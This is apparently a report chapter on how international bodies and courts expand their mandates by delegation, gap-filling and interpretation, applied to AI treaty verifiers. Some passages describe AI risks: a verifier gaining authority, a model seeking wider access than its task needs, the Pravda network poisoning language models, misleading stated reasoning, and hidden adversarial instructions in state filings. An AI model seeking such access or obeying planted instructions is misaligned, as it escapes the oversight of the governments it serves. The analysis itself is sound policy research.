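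In this case, a coalition of states was in charge. The staff gained the power to make a finding about guilt, which goes well beyond reporting what chemical was present, because one group of governments outvoted another. The staff still cannot punish anyone. Governments suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 through another vote at the conference.

### How common is growth?

These three cases are famous because the bodies grew, so they reveal little about how often such growth happens. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) provides a better sample. It scores 76 international organizations for every year they existed between 1950 and 2010. Its delegation scale runs from 0, where governments control everything, to 1, where independent bodies do.

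Among the 51 organizations that existed throughout 1975–2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24, about the difference between ad hoc arbitration and a standing tribunal that private parties can use and that can authorize retaliation. Pooling among governments rose from 0.29 to 0.35. In the full sample, delegation increased in 44 organizations, fell in five and never changed in 27.

Secretariats have almost always been limited to setting the agenda, and Hooghe and colleagues found only two that had ever taken final decisions. One was the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. They also found almost no link between how much authority an organization typically had and how much that authority changed, and concluded that delegation does not appear to lead to more delegation. This counts against the expectation that a broker with some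 power will keep accumulating more.

Lenz and colleagues followed 41 regional organizations up to 2019. In the 20 that existed continuously from 1975, the average delegation score doubled from 0.14 to 0.29, but growth slowed in the final decade. They attribute part of the difference between organizations to their founding texts. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc with open-ended aims, changed its institutions eight times and increased delegation each time. NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of the same period, had precise aims and changed its institutions only once, and only slightly.

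All these scores are based on formal rules, which count only if the institutions they describe actually existed. The scores would reflect the Additional Protocol more readily than a new practice of analyzing satellite images, so they probably understate informal growth. Monitoring and enforcement are relatively weak in most organizations, according to *The International Authority Database*, and these are the functions an AI verifier would most likely perform.

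### The organizations that died

Many international organizations don't last long enough to outgrow their mandates. States founded 561 intergovernmental organizations between 1815 and 2005, and by 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. Security organizations were more likely than most to end, and technical ones less likely. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

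Some international organizations survive only in name. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie kept up some activity while its members traded less with each other than their size and distance would predict. Trade is a rough test, since it can fall short for reasons no secretariat controls, but the result suggests that inactivity is far more common than domination. Gray also found that organizations with able staff and the autonomy to act were more likely to stay alive, so some of the independence that worries governments may also make an organization useful.

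Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, writes that international organizations very rarely die outright. Much of the apparent conflict with the 39% figure comes from what one counts. The 39% covers two centuries, two world wars and many small bodies, some of which states replaced with similar ones. Large organizations die less often. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, identify only 21 that have died since 1815.

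An organization that loses its purpose may also find another. The Marshall Plan took over the World Bank's original job of financing post-war reconstruction, and in the 1960s the bank's president, George Woods, turned it towards development and economic research. The body that had coordinated Marshall aid in Europe ran out of work when the aid ended, but its members kept meeting and in 1961 remade it as the OECD, which compares and advises on economic policy. In Gray's two histories, an official played the leading part in the first change and governments did in the second.

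### Which causes could apply to an AI?

How AI systems might outgrow their mandates can only be inferred from human organizations. Expertise would probably add to an AI verifier's authority, as it did for human officials. If the verifier alone could read the records of every large data centre, its classification of a training run as "suspicious" could become the working definition, much as officials came to define who counts as a refugee. Control of information should also add to its authority. Governments choosing how to respond to a new kind of cheating would rely on the system's account of it, and perhaps on its list of remedies, as the nuclear agency's board relied on the agency's staff.

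Problems that a verifier discovers during its work may be the most dependable cause of mandate growth, because the verifier doesn't have to seek more power. Suppose two states cap the size of training runs, and their verifier notices that a developer has split one forbidden run among many small sites that the agreement does not cover. Honest governments would have good reason to extend the verifier's access. After several such discoveries, it could be inspecting most of both countries' computing, even though each extension made sense when the governments granted it. If Lenz and colleagues are right, an agreement with open-ended aims would make this expansion easier.

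Careers, budgets and prestige are less relevant to an AI system than to the staff of an international organisation, but the developer's interests could play a similar role. Its managers might look for new uses for the system, as the IMF's leaders did for the Fund in quiet years. If training had left the model with a tendency to seek more data or wider access than its task requires, governments could not curb that tendency by cutting a budget.

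The OPCW gained more power through a majority vote, which could not happen in an agreement between only two states because neither could outvote the other. If other states joined later and the agreement adopted majority voting, either founder could be outvoted, as Russia was.

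## How have international courts gained power by interpreting treaties?

An international court can gain power without any vote by governments. To settle a case, judges have to decide what a treaty means, and often the treaty has no rule for the facts. They then infer one, usually from the treaty's purpose. The case may be trivial, but lawyers cite the new rule in later cases, and after enough of them it becomes settled law, even though no government signed a treaty containing it. Some inferred rules let more people sue or let treaty law override national law, which brings the court more cases and more chances to infer rules.

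### Implied powers

In September 1948 the militant group Lehi murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its staff. Until then only states had brought claims on behalf of injured people, and the UN Charter did not explicitly give the UN this power.

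In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice first asked whether the UN was a legal person. The Charter did not settle this, but the judges reasoned that the UN had to be one to carry out the tasks the Charter gave it. They then held that its rights depended on its purposes, which they could infer from the Charter's express words, its implications and the UN's later practice. Since the UN could hardly work through 58 foreign ministries at once, they concluded that its members must have given it the capacity to claim for its own losses. Finally, they asked whether it could also claim on behalf of staff who had been harmed. They held that it could, because staff on dangerous missions had to be able to count on the UN's protection, and relying on their own governments might compromise their independence.

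Under this doctrine of implied powers, an organization has the powers essential to its duties even if its founding treaty does not mention them. The judges cited a 1926 opinion on the International Labour Organization as precedent. They also held that the UN's legal personality did not depend on recognition by the state it was claiming against. That mattered because Israel was not yet a UN member. It joined a month after the opinion and paid compensation in 1950.

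The court agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, but split 11 to 4 on whether it could also claim for victims. Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, argued that an implied power must be necessary to exercise a power that members had expressly granted. He saw no such need here, because the victim's own government could still bring a claim. The International Monetary Fund, the World Health Organization and several other bodies had similar clauses on staff independence, and he doubted that all of them could make diplomatic claims. In his view, states could agree to give the UN this power if they wanted it to have it.

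Hackworth and the majority disagreed about the word "necessary". To Hackworth, a power was necessary if the organization could not do its job without it. The majority's meaning was closer to a power the organization needed to do its job well. This looser reading gives judges a lot of discretion, since almost any useful power helps an organization do its job well.

The doctrine of implied powers has had legal and political limits. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused, by 11 votes to 3, to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* explains that international organizations have only the powers that states give them, and that the health effects of a weapon do not depend on its legality. The political limit had appeared earlier, after the court advised in 1962 that all UN members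 had to share the costs of peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay, and in 1965 the United States gave up trying to suspend the Soviet vote in the General Assembly.

### Van Gend en Loos and the right to sue

The European Court of Justice, by contrast, enlarged its own role. In 1957 six states signed the treaty that created the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Article 12 forbade them to raise customs duties on trade with one another, and it did not mention private companies. If a government broke the rule, the European Commission (the Community's executive) or another member state could take it to the court. Article 177 separately let national courts ask the European judges what the treaty meant.

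In September 1960 a Dutch transport company, Van Gend & Loos, imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it 8% duty. The company argued that the rate had been 3% when the treaty took effect and that the authorities had raised it by moving the product to another tariff heading. A Dutch customs tribunal asked the European court whether a company could rely on Article 12 of the treaty in a national court.

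Three of the six governments filed observations, and all three opposed the company. The Netherlands warned that a ruling for the company could make states less willing to cooperate in future. The advocate-general, who advises the court, proposed ruling that Article 12 imposed a duty only on states.

The judges disagreed with all of them. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), the treaty had created "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects included both states and their citizens. The judges pointed out that the preamble mentioned peoples as well as governments. They also reasoned that Article 177 would make little sense unless people could invoke Community law in national courts. And because Article 12 was a clear, unconditional prohibition, a national judge could apply it without new legislation, a principle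 lawyers call direct effect.

The ruling also let individuals help police the treaty. Any importer with a customs bill could now start a case, and the judges wrote that "the vigilance of individuals concerned to protect their rights" would add to the supervision by the Commission and governments. But the judges left it to the Dutch tribunal to decide whether the duty had actually risen, so the ruling added to national courts' work without taking any away.

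### Costa v ENEL and precedence over national law

Direct effect left open what a national judge should do when a treaty rule conflicted with a later national law. Italy nationalized its electricity industry in December 1962. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the affected companies, disputed an electricity bill in a minor court in Milan and argued that the nationalization broke the treaty. Italy had adopted the treaty by an ordinary law in 1957, and a later law normally prevails over an earlier one. Italy's Constitutional Court applied that principle in March 1964. When the Milan judge referred a question to the European court, the Italian government called the question "absolutely inadmissible".

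In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the European Court of Justice ruled that Community law prevailed over national law, even later national law, although the EEC Treaty had no clause on precedence. The judges reasoned that treaty obligations would be "merely contingent" if a state could escape them by passing a law. The treaty also allowed states to depart from certain rules with permission, which they wouldn't need if they could do so by passing an ordinary law. The judges concluded that the states had accepted a "permanent limitation of their sovereign rights".

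The argument is weaker than its confident wording suggests, because it would apply to any treaty whose signatories could legislate their way out. International law usually deals with this by holding the state responsible for a breach, without requiring national judges to set the national law aside. The court therefore needed its claim that this treaty differed from ordinary ones, and that claim relied heavily on its own ruling a year earlier in Van Gend en Loos.

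The ruling had little immediate effect on Italy, which lost on the principle but kept its state electricity company. Of the four treaty articles Costa relied on, two gave him no rights he could enforce in court. The other two forbade only certain kinds of discrimination, and the Milan court had to decide whether Italy had committed any.

*Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) counts the precedence of EU law among the most fundamental parts of the EU's constitutional order. Yet the governments have never written it into the treaties, as EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* notes. They came closest in 2007, when they attached a declaration to the Lisbon Treaty that recalled the court's case law.

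### Why the rulings held

The European Court of Justice had no police and could not jail ministers who ignored its rulings. But when a national court asked it how to interpret European law, the national court then applied the answer in its own judgment. A government that ignored that judgment would have been defying its own judiciary, which is far more awkward than defying a foreign court. Companies with money at stake brought the cases and paid the lawyers.

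National judges had reason to cooperate, because the precedence of European law allowed even a junior judge to set aside a statute, a power that many legal systems reserved for a constitutional court or denied to judges altogether. The highest courts had more power to lose and were slower to accept precedence. Italy's Constitutional Court accepted in 1984 that ordinary judges could set aside conflicting national laws, and France's highest administrative court followed in 1989. Germany's Constitutional Court has never accepted precedence without conditions, and in 2020 it declared that the European court had exceeded its powers in a ruling on central-bank bond purchases.

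### Did the governments lose control?

The political scientist Karen Alter argues that the European Court of Justice escaped the control of the governments that created it. In her account, politicians cared about a ruling's immediate effects, while judges cared about the rule they were establishing. The court could therefore announce a major principle in a case that did governments little harm. By the time the principle seriously hurt their interests, national courts had adopted it, and governments could reverse it only by unanimously amending the treaty.

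Geoffrey Garrett, another political scientist, thought governments had more to do with the court's growing power. They wanted a common market and needed someone to identify cheating, so they tolerated rulings that served that purpose. He thought the judges also knew which governments could hurt them and avoided decisions that a powerful government would refuse to obey.

Van Gend en Loos partly supports Alter, because half the member governments objected and lost. It doesn't refute Garrett, since the ruling enforced a customs union that the same governments wanted. Cases with more money at stake are a better test. In 1976 the court held that women could sue employers directly for equal pay. Britain and Ireland warned of the cost of back pay, and the judges barred claims for periods before the ruling, except by people who had already started proceedings. In 1990 the court extended equal pay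 to many workplace pensions. The governments then added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the ruling's effect on pensions already earned by that date.

Researchers using statistical evidence disagree about how much governments constrain the European Court of Justice. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla found that the court was less likely to rule against a government when other governments had filed briefs on its side, which suggests that judges feared governments would defy or reverse their rulings. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell replied that reversal was seldom a credible threat and that the court usually ruled as the law and the European Commission's arguments would predict.

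Alter and Garrett both concentrate on the court and the governments, but the Commission also helped the judges. *The 'Van Gend en Loos moment'* questions the usual picture of a "solitary Court" presenting a finished theory to the world, and the case record supports that doubt. The Commission argued in Van Gend en Loos that national judges must apply Community rules over later national laws, and the court adopted that position the following year in Costa. The evidence as a whole fits a court with considerable freedom, which governments limited when a ruling burdened them enough that they all agreed on a response.

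### The Appellate Body's stricter instructions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with a court-like system for trade disputes. Under the previous trade agreement, the losing state could block a ruling. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. A panel of three heard each case first. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms and heard appeals in groups of three.

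Governments tried to limit the power of the WTO's dispute settlement system. Under its founding text, rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. Under the same article, the system is also meant to "clarify" existing provisions using the customary rules for interpreting treaties. The two are hard to reconcile, because clarifying an ambiguous rule usually leaves one side with more rights than it thought it had. *"Clarifying" WTO Provisions Through the DSU* (2010), a post on a trade-law blog, describes a search for the origins of the wording that found little.

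### The zeroing cases

The fiercest dispute was over "zeroing", a method of calculating how much a company has dumped. A company "dumps" a product when it exports it for less than its normal price at home, and the importing country may then charge an extra duty to cancel the difference. Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 at home and exports three units for $90, $100 and $110. The average export price is also $100, so on average there is no dumping. Under zeroing, officials count the $10 shortfall on the first unit but treat the $10 surplus on the third as zero. They therefore find $10 of dumping on $300 of exports and can charge a duty of about 3.3%.

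The WTO's anti-dumping agreement did not mention zeroing. It required a "fair comparison" of prices and, under the usual method, an average of "all comparable export transactions". In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled against the European Community's use of zeroing on bed linen from India. It then ruled against the United States in a series of cases.

The United States objected that negotiators had argued about zeroing and had never agreed to ban it. It also relied on an unusual clause in the anti-dumping agreement, which requires panels to accept a national authority's measure if it rests on one of several permissible readings of a provision. Several panels had read the text as the United States did, which suggested that its reading was at least permissible.

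In a dispute between the United States and Mexico over stainless steel, a WTO panel accepted zeroing in periodic reviews of duties, openly departing from the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel and held that panels should resolve the same legal question in the same way unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The United States saw this as a second overreach, because no WTO agreement made earlier rulings binding in later disputes.

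The rulings have a serious defence. Dumping is a property of a product as a whole, so officials who disregard the high-priced sales have not measured it. The customary rules of interpretation can leave only one permissible reading, even where a text looks ambiguous. The Appellate Body also had to address every issue that a party appealed, and could not send difficult issues back to the negotiators. Companies could hardly plan if the legality of a duty depended on which three people heard the case.

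The clause on permissible readings still makes the American complaint stronger here than in most disputes. In a 2009 case, one Appellate Body member acknowledged that both sides had substantial arguments, but wrote that the debate had to end somewhere. The need to end a debate is a good reason for a court to stick to its answer, but it does little to show that the other answer is impermissible. The United States nevertheless stopped zeroing in most of its calculations, in steps in 2007 and 2012.

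### How one state stopped the Appellate Body

The United States could not easily overturn the rulings of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, but it could block appointments to the body, which required consensus among WTO members. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean judge and criticized rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving one judge when each appeal required three.

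Pelc describes the United States, which disabled the tribunal, as its "principal architect". Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can appeal to a body that has no members, and the ruling has no legal effect while the appeal is pending.

Nineteen WTO members, including China and the European Union, launched an interim substitute in 2020, under which they send appeals against one another to arbitration (Zhou, *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*). Barbados has since become the 60th WTO member to join (Nation News, *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes*). The United States, whose objections made the arrangement necessary, has not joined and so is not bound by it.

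On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States refused, as it had the group's previous 101 proposals, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American delegation repeated that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and referred to the 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 that it had identified the month before. The 132 members' support for appointments does not mean that they approve of every ruling. At the same meeting Brazil requested a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. Even if Brazil wins, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

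WTO members have discussed reform since 2022, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting in the autumn of 2026 ended without concrete results. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*).

### When courts expand

Compulsory jurisdiction gives a court a steady supply of cases, including ones the accused state would rather avoid. The European court and the Appellate Body both had it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented in some form, so it has fewer chances to build one ruling on another. But compulsory jurisdiction alone does not protect a court, as the Appellate Body's collapse shows.

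It mattered more that the European court had companies to bring cases and national judges to enforce its rulings. Only governments can bring WTO disputes, and American law bars private parties from suing on the basis of WTO agreements. The European court held in 1999 that WTO agreements could not normally be used to challenge European laws. A state that wins at the WTO may get permission to impose trade penalties, but a large economy can often withstand penalties from a small one.

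Copying the European rules does not guarantee such allies. The Andean Community gave its court the rules of direct effect and precedence from the start, but Alter and the legal scholar Laurence Helfer found that national judges sent it questions almost entirely about patents and trademarks, and that the court rarely tried to extend its reach beyond those subjects.

The third condition is that rulings are hard to reverse. A state that dislikes a ruling can try to overturn it or to disable the court, and both are hard in Europe. Any government can veto the appointment of a judge, but a judge whose term has ended stays until a successor arrives. At the WTO, overturning an interpretation takes a three-quarters majority, but a single state could empty the Appellate Body by vetoing appointments, because members left when their terms ended. The difficulty of overturning rulings may even have encouraged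 the United States to block appointments, since it had tried and failed to have zeroing restored through negotiation.

Governments can also act together to disable a court. In 2008, after farmers sued Zimbabwe, the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled that the country's seizure of white-owned farms had broken the community's treaty. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the farmers had no ally strong enough to make it obey. The region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and decided two years later that any new version would hear only disputes between states.

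These conditions can be applied to an AI broker only by inference. An agreement that sent every dispute to the system would give it compulsory jurisdiction. If the parties were two rival states, its interpretations would automatically be hard to overturn, since either state could refuse. It is harder to predict who would support the broker, but companies that used its findings in domestic lawsuits might. Much would also depend on what happened by default when the broker's term ended. If it stayed in service until both states agreed on a replacement, either could keep it in place by withholding agreement, but if its mandate lapsed unless both renewed it, either could shut it down by doing nothing.

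## What happens when an AI verifier must fill the gaps in a treaty?

Gap-filling means deciding what an agreement requires where its text is silent or ambiguous. Judges do this only when someone brings them a case, but an AI verifier could do it every day, since every finding of a breach involves some interpretation.

### Why treaties have gaps

Some gaps are accidental, because negotiators cannot foresee every technology, but others are deliberate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to convert launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet side would not accept a definition of "heavy". The Americans stated their own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union, and both sides signed. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced and counted as heavy under the American definition,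 but not under any definition the Soviet Union had accepted.

Without the vagueness about which missiles counted as "heavy", there might have been no agreement. A verifier that had to report whether the SS-19 was "heavy" would have given one government a point it had failed to win in the negotiations.

### What an interpreter must weigh

The standard rules for interpreting treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The United States never ratified it but accepts its rules on interpretation as customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also consider later agreements about the treaty's meaning,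 later practice that shows such agreement, and other international law that applies between the parties. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

Article 32 lets an interpreter also consult the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the states made the treaty. The interpreter may use these to confirm a reading, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result.

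The articles list what to weigh but give no weights. Two competent lawyers can follow them faithfully and disagree.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying space-based systems. Article II defined an anti-ballistic missile system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. This definition became important in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan began a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space.

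On the traditional reading, the word "currently" made the list a set of examples, so a laser that could shoot down missiles counted as a missile defence system and the treaty banned testing one in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad" reading, which the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had developed. On this reading the list was the definition, and the ban covered only the technology of 1972. Sofaer's best evidence was a statement attached to the treaty, under which the parties would discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". He argued that this statement had no purpose if the treaty already covered such systems.

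Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the treaty allowed both sides to develop fixed, land-based systems, and that the statement stopped them from deploying new kinds of these without further agreement.

Both camps argued from the materials the Vienna Convention lists. They cited the text, the attached statement, what officials had told Congress since 1972, and a classified negotiating record. Sofaer thought the record showed that the Soviets had never agreed to ban tests of future technology. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the broad reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the record himself. The administration maintained that the broad reading was legally justified but kept its programme within the traditional one. The Clinton administration formally abandoned the broad reading in 1993.

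The treaty's coverage of a whole class of weapons therefore depended on the meaning of one definition. Senators, allies and former negotiators argued over it for eight years. A verifier that had to report on a laser test in 1986 would have needed an answer within days.

### One training run or ten?

Suppose a treaty bans AI training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A laboratory makes ten linked runs of 2×10^23 operations each and merges the results into one model. Each run uses a fifth of the limit, but together they use 2×10^24 operations, twice the limit.

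The ordinary meaning of "training run" favours the laboratory, since engineers would probably describe this work as ten runs. The treaty's purpose favours the opposite reading. If the parties wanted to prevent very capable models, a limit that anyone can avoid by splitting the work achieves little. Context might help if another article required developers to declare "each run and any model derived from it". The negotiating record might show that one side proposed the words "cumulative total" and the other struck them out. The parties might have rejected the idea, or they might have thought the words unnecessary.

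At least three readings are defensible, and each has effects well beyond this laboratory.

| Meaning of "training run" | Result for the laboratory | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| One job from start to finish | Ten permitted runs | Any developer can avoid the limit by splitting its work |
| All the computing that shaped the final model | A breach, at 2×10^24 | A firm that spends 2×10^23 adapting a published model that took 9×10^23 to train is also in breach, at 1.1×10^24 |
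| All the runs that a developer planned as one project | A breach, at 2×10^24 | The verifier needs access to developers' plans |

Even under the second reading, the verifier must decide whether to warn the laboratory after the fifth run. Five merged runs total exactly 10^24, which is not above the limit, so the laboratory breaks the rule only with the sixth.

### How answers become law

Suppose the verifier adopts the second reading. This formally settles one case, but other laboratories know that the same model with the same instructions will probably give them the same answer, so they plan around it as they would around a rule. They then have new questions, such as whether computing used to generate training data counts, and whether an old model counts in full if it contributes 5% of the merged weights. The verifier's answers build on one another, much as the European court's early rulings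 did.

A verifier that answered 300 questions a day that the treaty left open would produce more than 100,000 answers a year. The International Court of Justice has decided fewer than 200 cases in eight decades. The court publishes its reasons, often with dissents, and each ruling is big enough for a government to notice, but few governments would appeal against a verifier's finding about 5% of a model's weights.

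The verifier's answers would not automatically change the treaty's legal meaning. Under Article 31, later practice counts only if it shows that the parties agree, and the verifier is not a party. But the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. If both governments received every answer for ten years and objected to none, a lawyer could argue that they had accepted all the answers, which together would form a detailed code on AI training that nobody had negotiated.

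An AI verifier's consistency would make this more likely. When human inspectors disagree about a rule, governments learn that the text is unclear. A single model could apply the same mistaken reading everywhere, and it would look like settled practice. All this is inference.

### The Treaty-Following AI proposal

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, is the most detailed proposal for having AI interpret treaties. Each state would use its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. These agents would obey their government unless an action would violate a designated treaty. The proposal responds to the danger of "henchmen", agents that serve a state without regard for law. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because doing so helped its government, and rivals could not tell this from deliberate cheating by the government. Agents that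 refused to break treaties could also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, although each state would still have to verify that the other had deployed them.

Before acting, an agent would reason through a series of steps:

1. It looks for possible treaty problems in its goal or its plan.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it may consult other international law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal, and it ranks the readings.
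4. It judges whether the likelihood of a breach falls within an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty might define.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to reach the goal.

A government might tell such an agent to schedule the ten linked runs. If the agent estimates a 40% chance that they count as one run, it would refuse under a treaty that allows a 10% risk but go ahead under one that allows 50%. The risk threshold can therefore matter as much as the definition.

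Under the proposal, agents could look up stored reasoning from similar cases, since a full legal analysis before every action would take a lot of resources. This reasoning would work much like precedent, except that no court would have approved it.

The proposal offers two ways to settle what the treaty's text means. In one, agents apply the Vienna rules themselves. They might have to choose between the "best" reading, which a neutral judge would reach, and a "defensible" one that favours their own state. According to the proposal, governments are likely to want some favouritism and might tolerate small differences in how each side's agents behave. But a difference over what counts as a training run would be serious, because one side could then train models that the other side's agents refused to build.

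Agents that look for evidence of state practice can also be deceived. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. One remedy is to restrict agents to authenticated records. More controversially, the paper suggests that the agents' own decisions, perhaps hundreds of thousands per agent each year, could count as state practice and so stabilize the treaty's meaning, which would let AI decisions directly shape the law.

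The other approach is to write special definitions and rules of interpretation into the treaty and make a human tribunal its authoritative interpreter. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, and ten linked runs would be an obvious first case. This design is safer for states that want to keep control of the text, though the tribunal might also drift from what they intended. The proposal acknowledges this risk and cites the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body as a warning.

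*Treaty-Following AI* rejects international legal personality for AI agents, because that status would separate them from the states whose promises they are supposed to guarantee. It proposes treating an agent's acts as the state's own under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, because the state instructs the agent, supplies its computing power and can switch it off. It also recommends that treaties name the agents they cover. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent might reason that it was not bound because it was neither a signatory nor an organ of the state.

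This solution is hard to apply to a verifier that two rivals run together. If neither rival could instruct it or switch it off alone, a state harmed by a wrong finding might have nobody to hold responsible.

### How stable are models' interpretations?

The main experiments on rewording come from domestic law. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios and asked whether an insurance policy covered a loss, given how ordinary speakers would understand a key word. They worded each question nine ways without changing its content. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes or no", and others asked whether the person was *not* covered or whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same answer across all nine wordings. GPT-4 did better than most, giving the same answer in at least eight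 wordings for 68 of the 138 scenarios.

These numbers probably understate what a current system could do. Most of the models were small, the test took the first word of each reply as the answer, and some of the wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. Purushothama and colleagues report that in a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others, GPT-5 gave fairly consistent answers across rewordings when it reasoned first, but those answers still did not match human judgements well.

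An AI verifier can also give different answers to identical wording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the same 500 questions about which party should win a case. The models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same text. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. A government that received a well-argued finding against it could not tell from the argument that another run might have cleared it.

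An AI verifier's stated reasons may also be misleading. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify customary international law but did not use that method to reach their answers. The models relied instead on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups.

Stable answers have little value by themselves. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios in the simplest wording. A good interpreter changes its answer when a relevant fact changes and ignores irrelevant changes. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) bases its tests of legal AI on this distinction, and one test mixes adversarial instructions into the facts of a case. A state could hide similar instructions in the declarations it files with a verifier.

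As models give more consistent answers, the problem shifts from unreliability toward unintended lawmaking. Nobody can plan around a verifier whose answer depends on whether "yes" or "no" is listed first. But states can plan around consistent answers, so a verifier that gives them creates rules, even if its readings differ from those the parties would have chosen.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

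A private arbitration body already offers an AI system that drafts rulings. The American Arbitration Association and its international division announced on 3 November 2025 that their AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards, and notes that both sides must opt in. According to Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, the system also excludes cases with complicated facts.

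The system learned from arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases (Faegre Drinker, 2026). It summarizes the claims and evidence, and the parties check the summary. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued an award, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association nevertheless planned to extend it to other kinds of case later that year. The savings it advertised, at least 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost, were still forecasts.

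An AI verifier for an arms treaty would have a harder job, because it would have no archive of 1,500 similar cases and the parties might hide or falsify evidence. The check on the summary is worth copying, since it lets the parties correct the facts before the system applies any rule.

Human sign-off would be harder to copy at scale. An official who had to approve 300 findings in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each. In arbitration, a Canadian decision has already set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when an award has no obvious errors.

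### Sending unclear cases back to the parties

States could avoid all this by having the verifier return every unclear case to their governments. No state would then be bound by a meaning it had not accepted, and gaps that negotiators left on purpose would stay open until they chose to close them. In terms of the earlier tests, each new interpretation would need fresh consent.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union took questions to a joint commission. In 1978, six years after the treaty was signed, the commission agreed on what it meant to test a component "in an ABM mode". Other questions took longer or stalled. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, but it exempted radars for tracking objects in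 space. The Soviet Union insisted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking, but in 1989 it admitted the violation.

AI training would leave far less time. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, would complete all ten of the laboratory's runs in about six days. Staff could train the model and copy it before a commission agreed on a date to meet.

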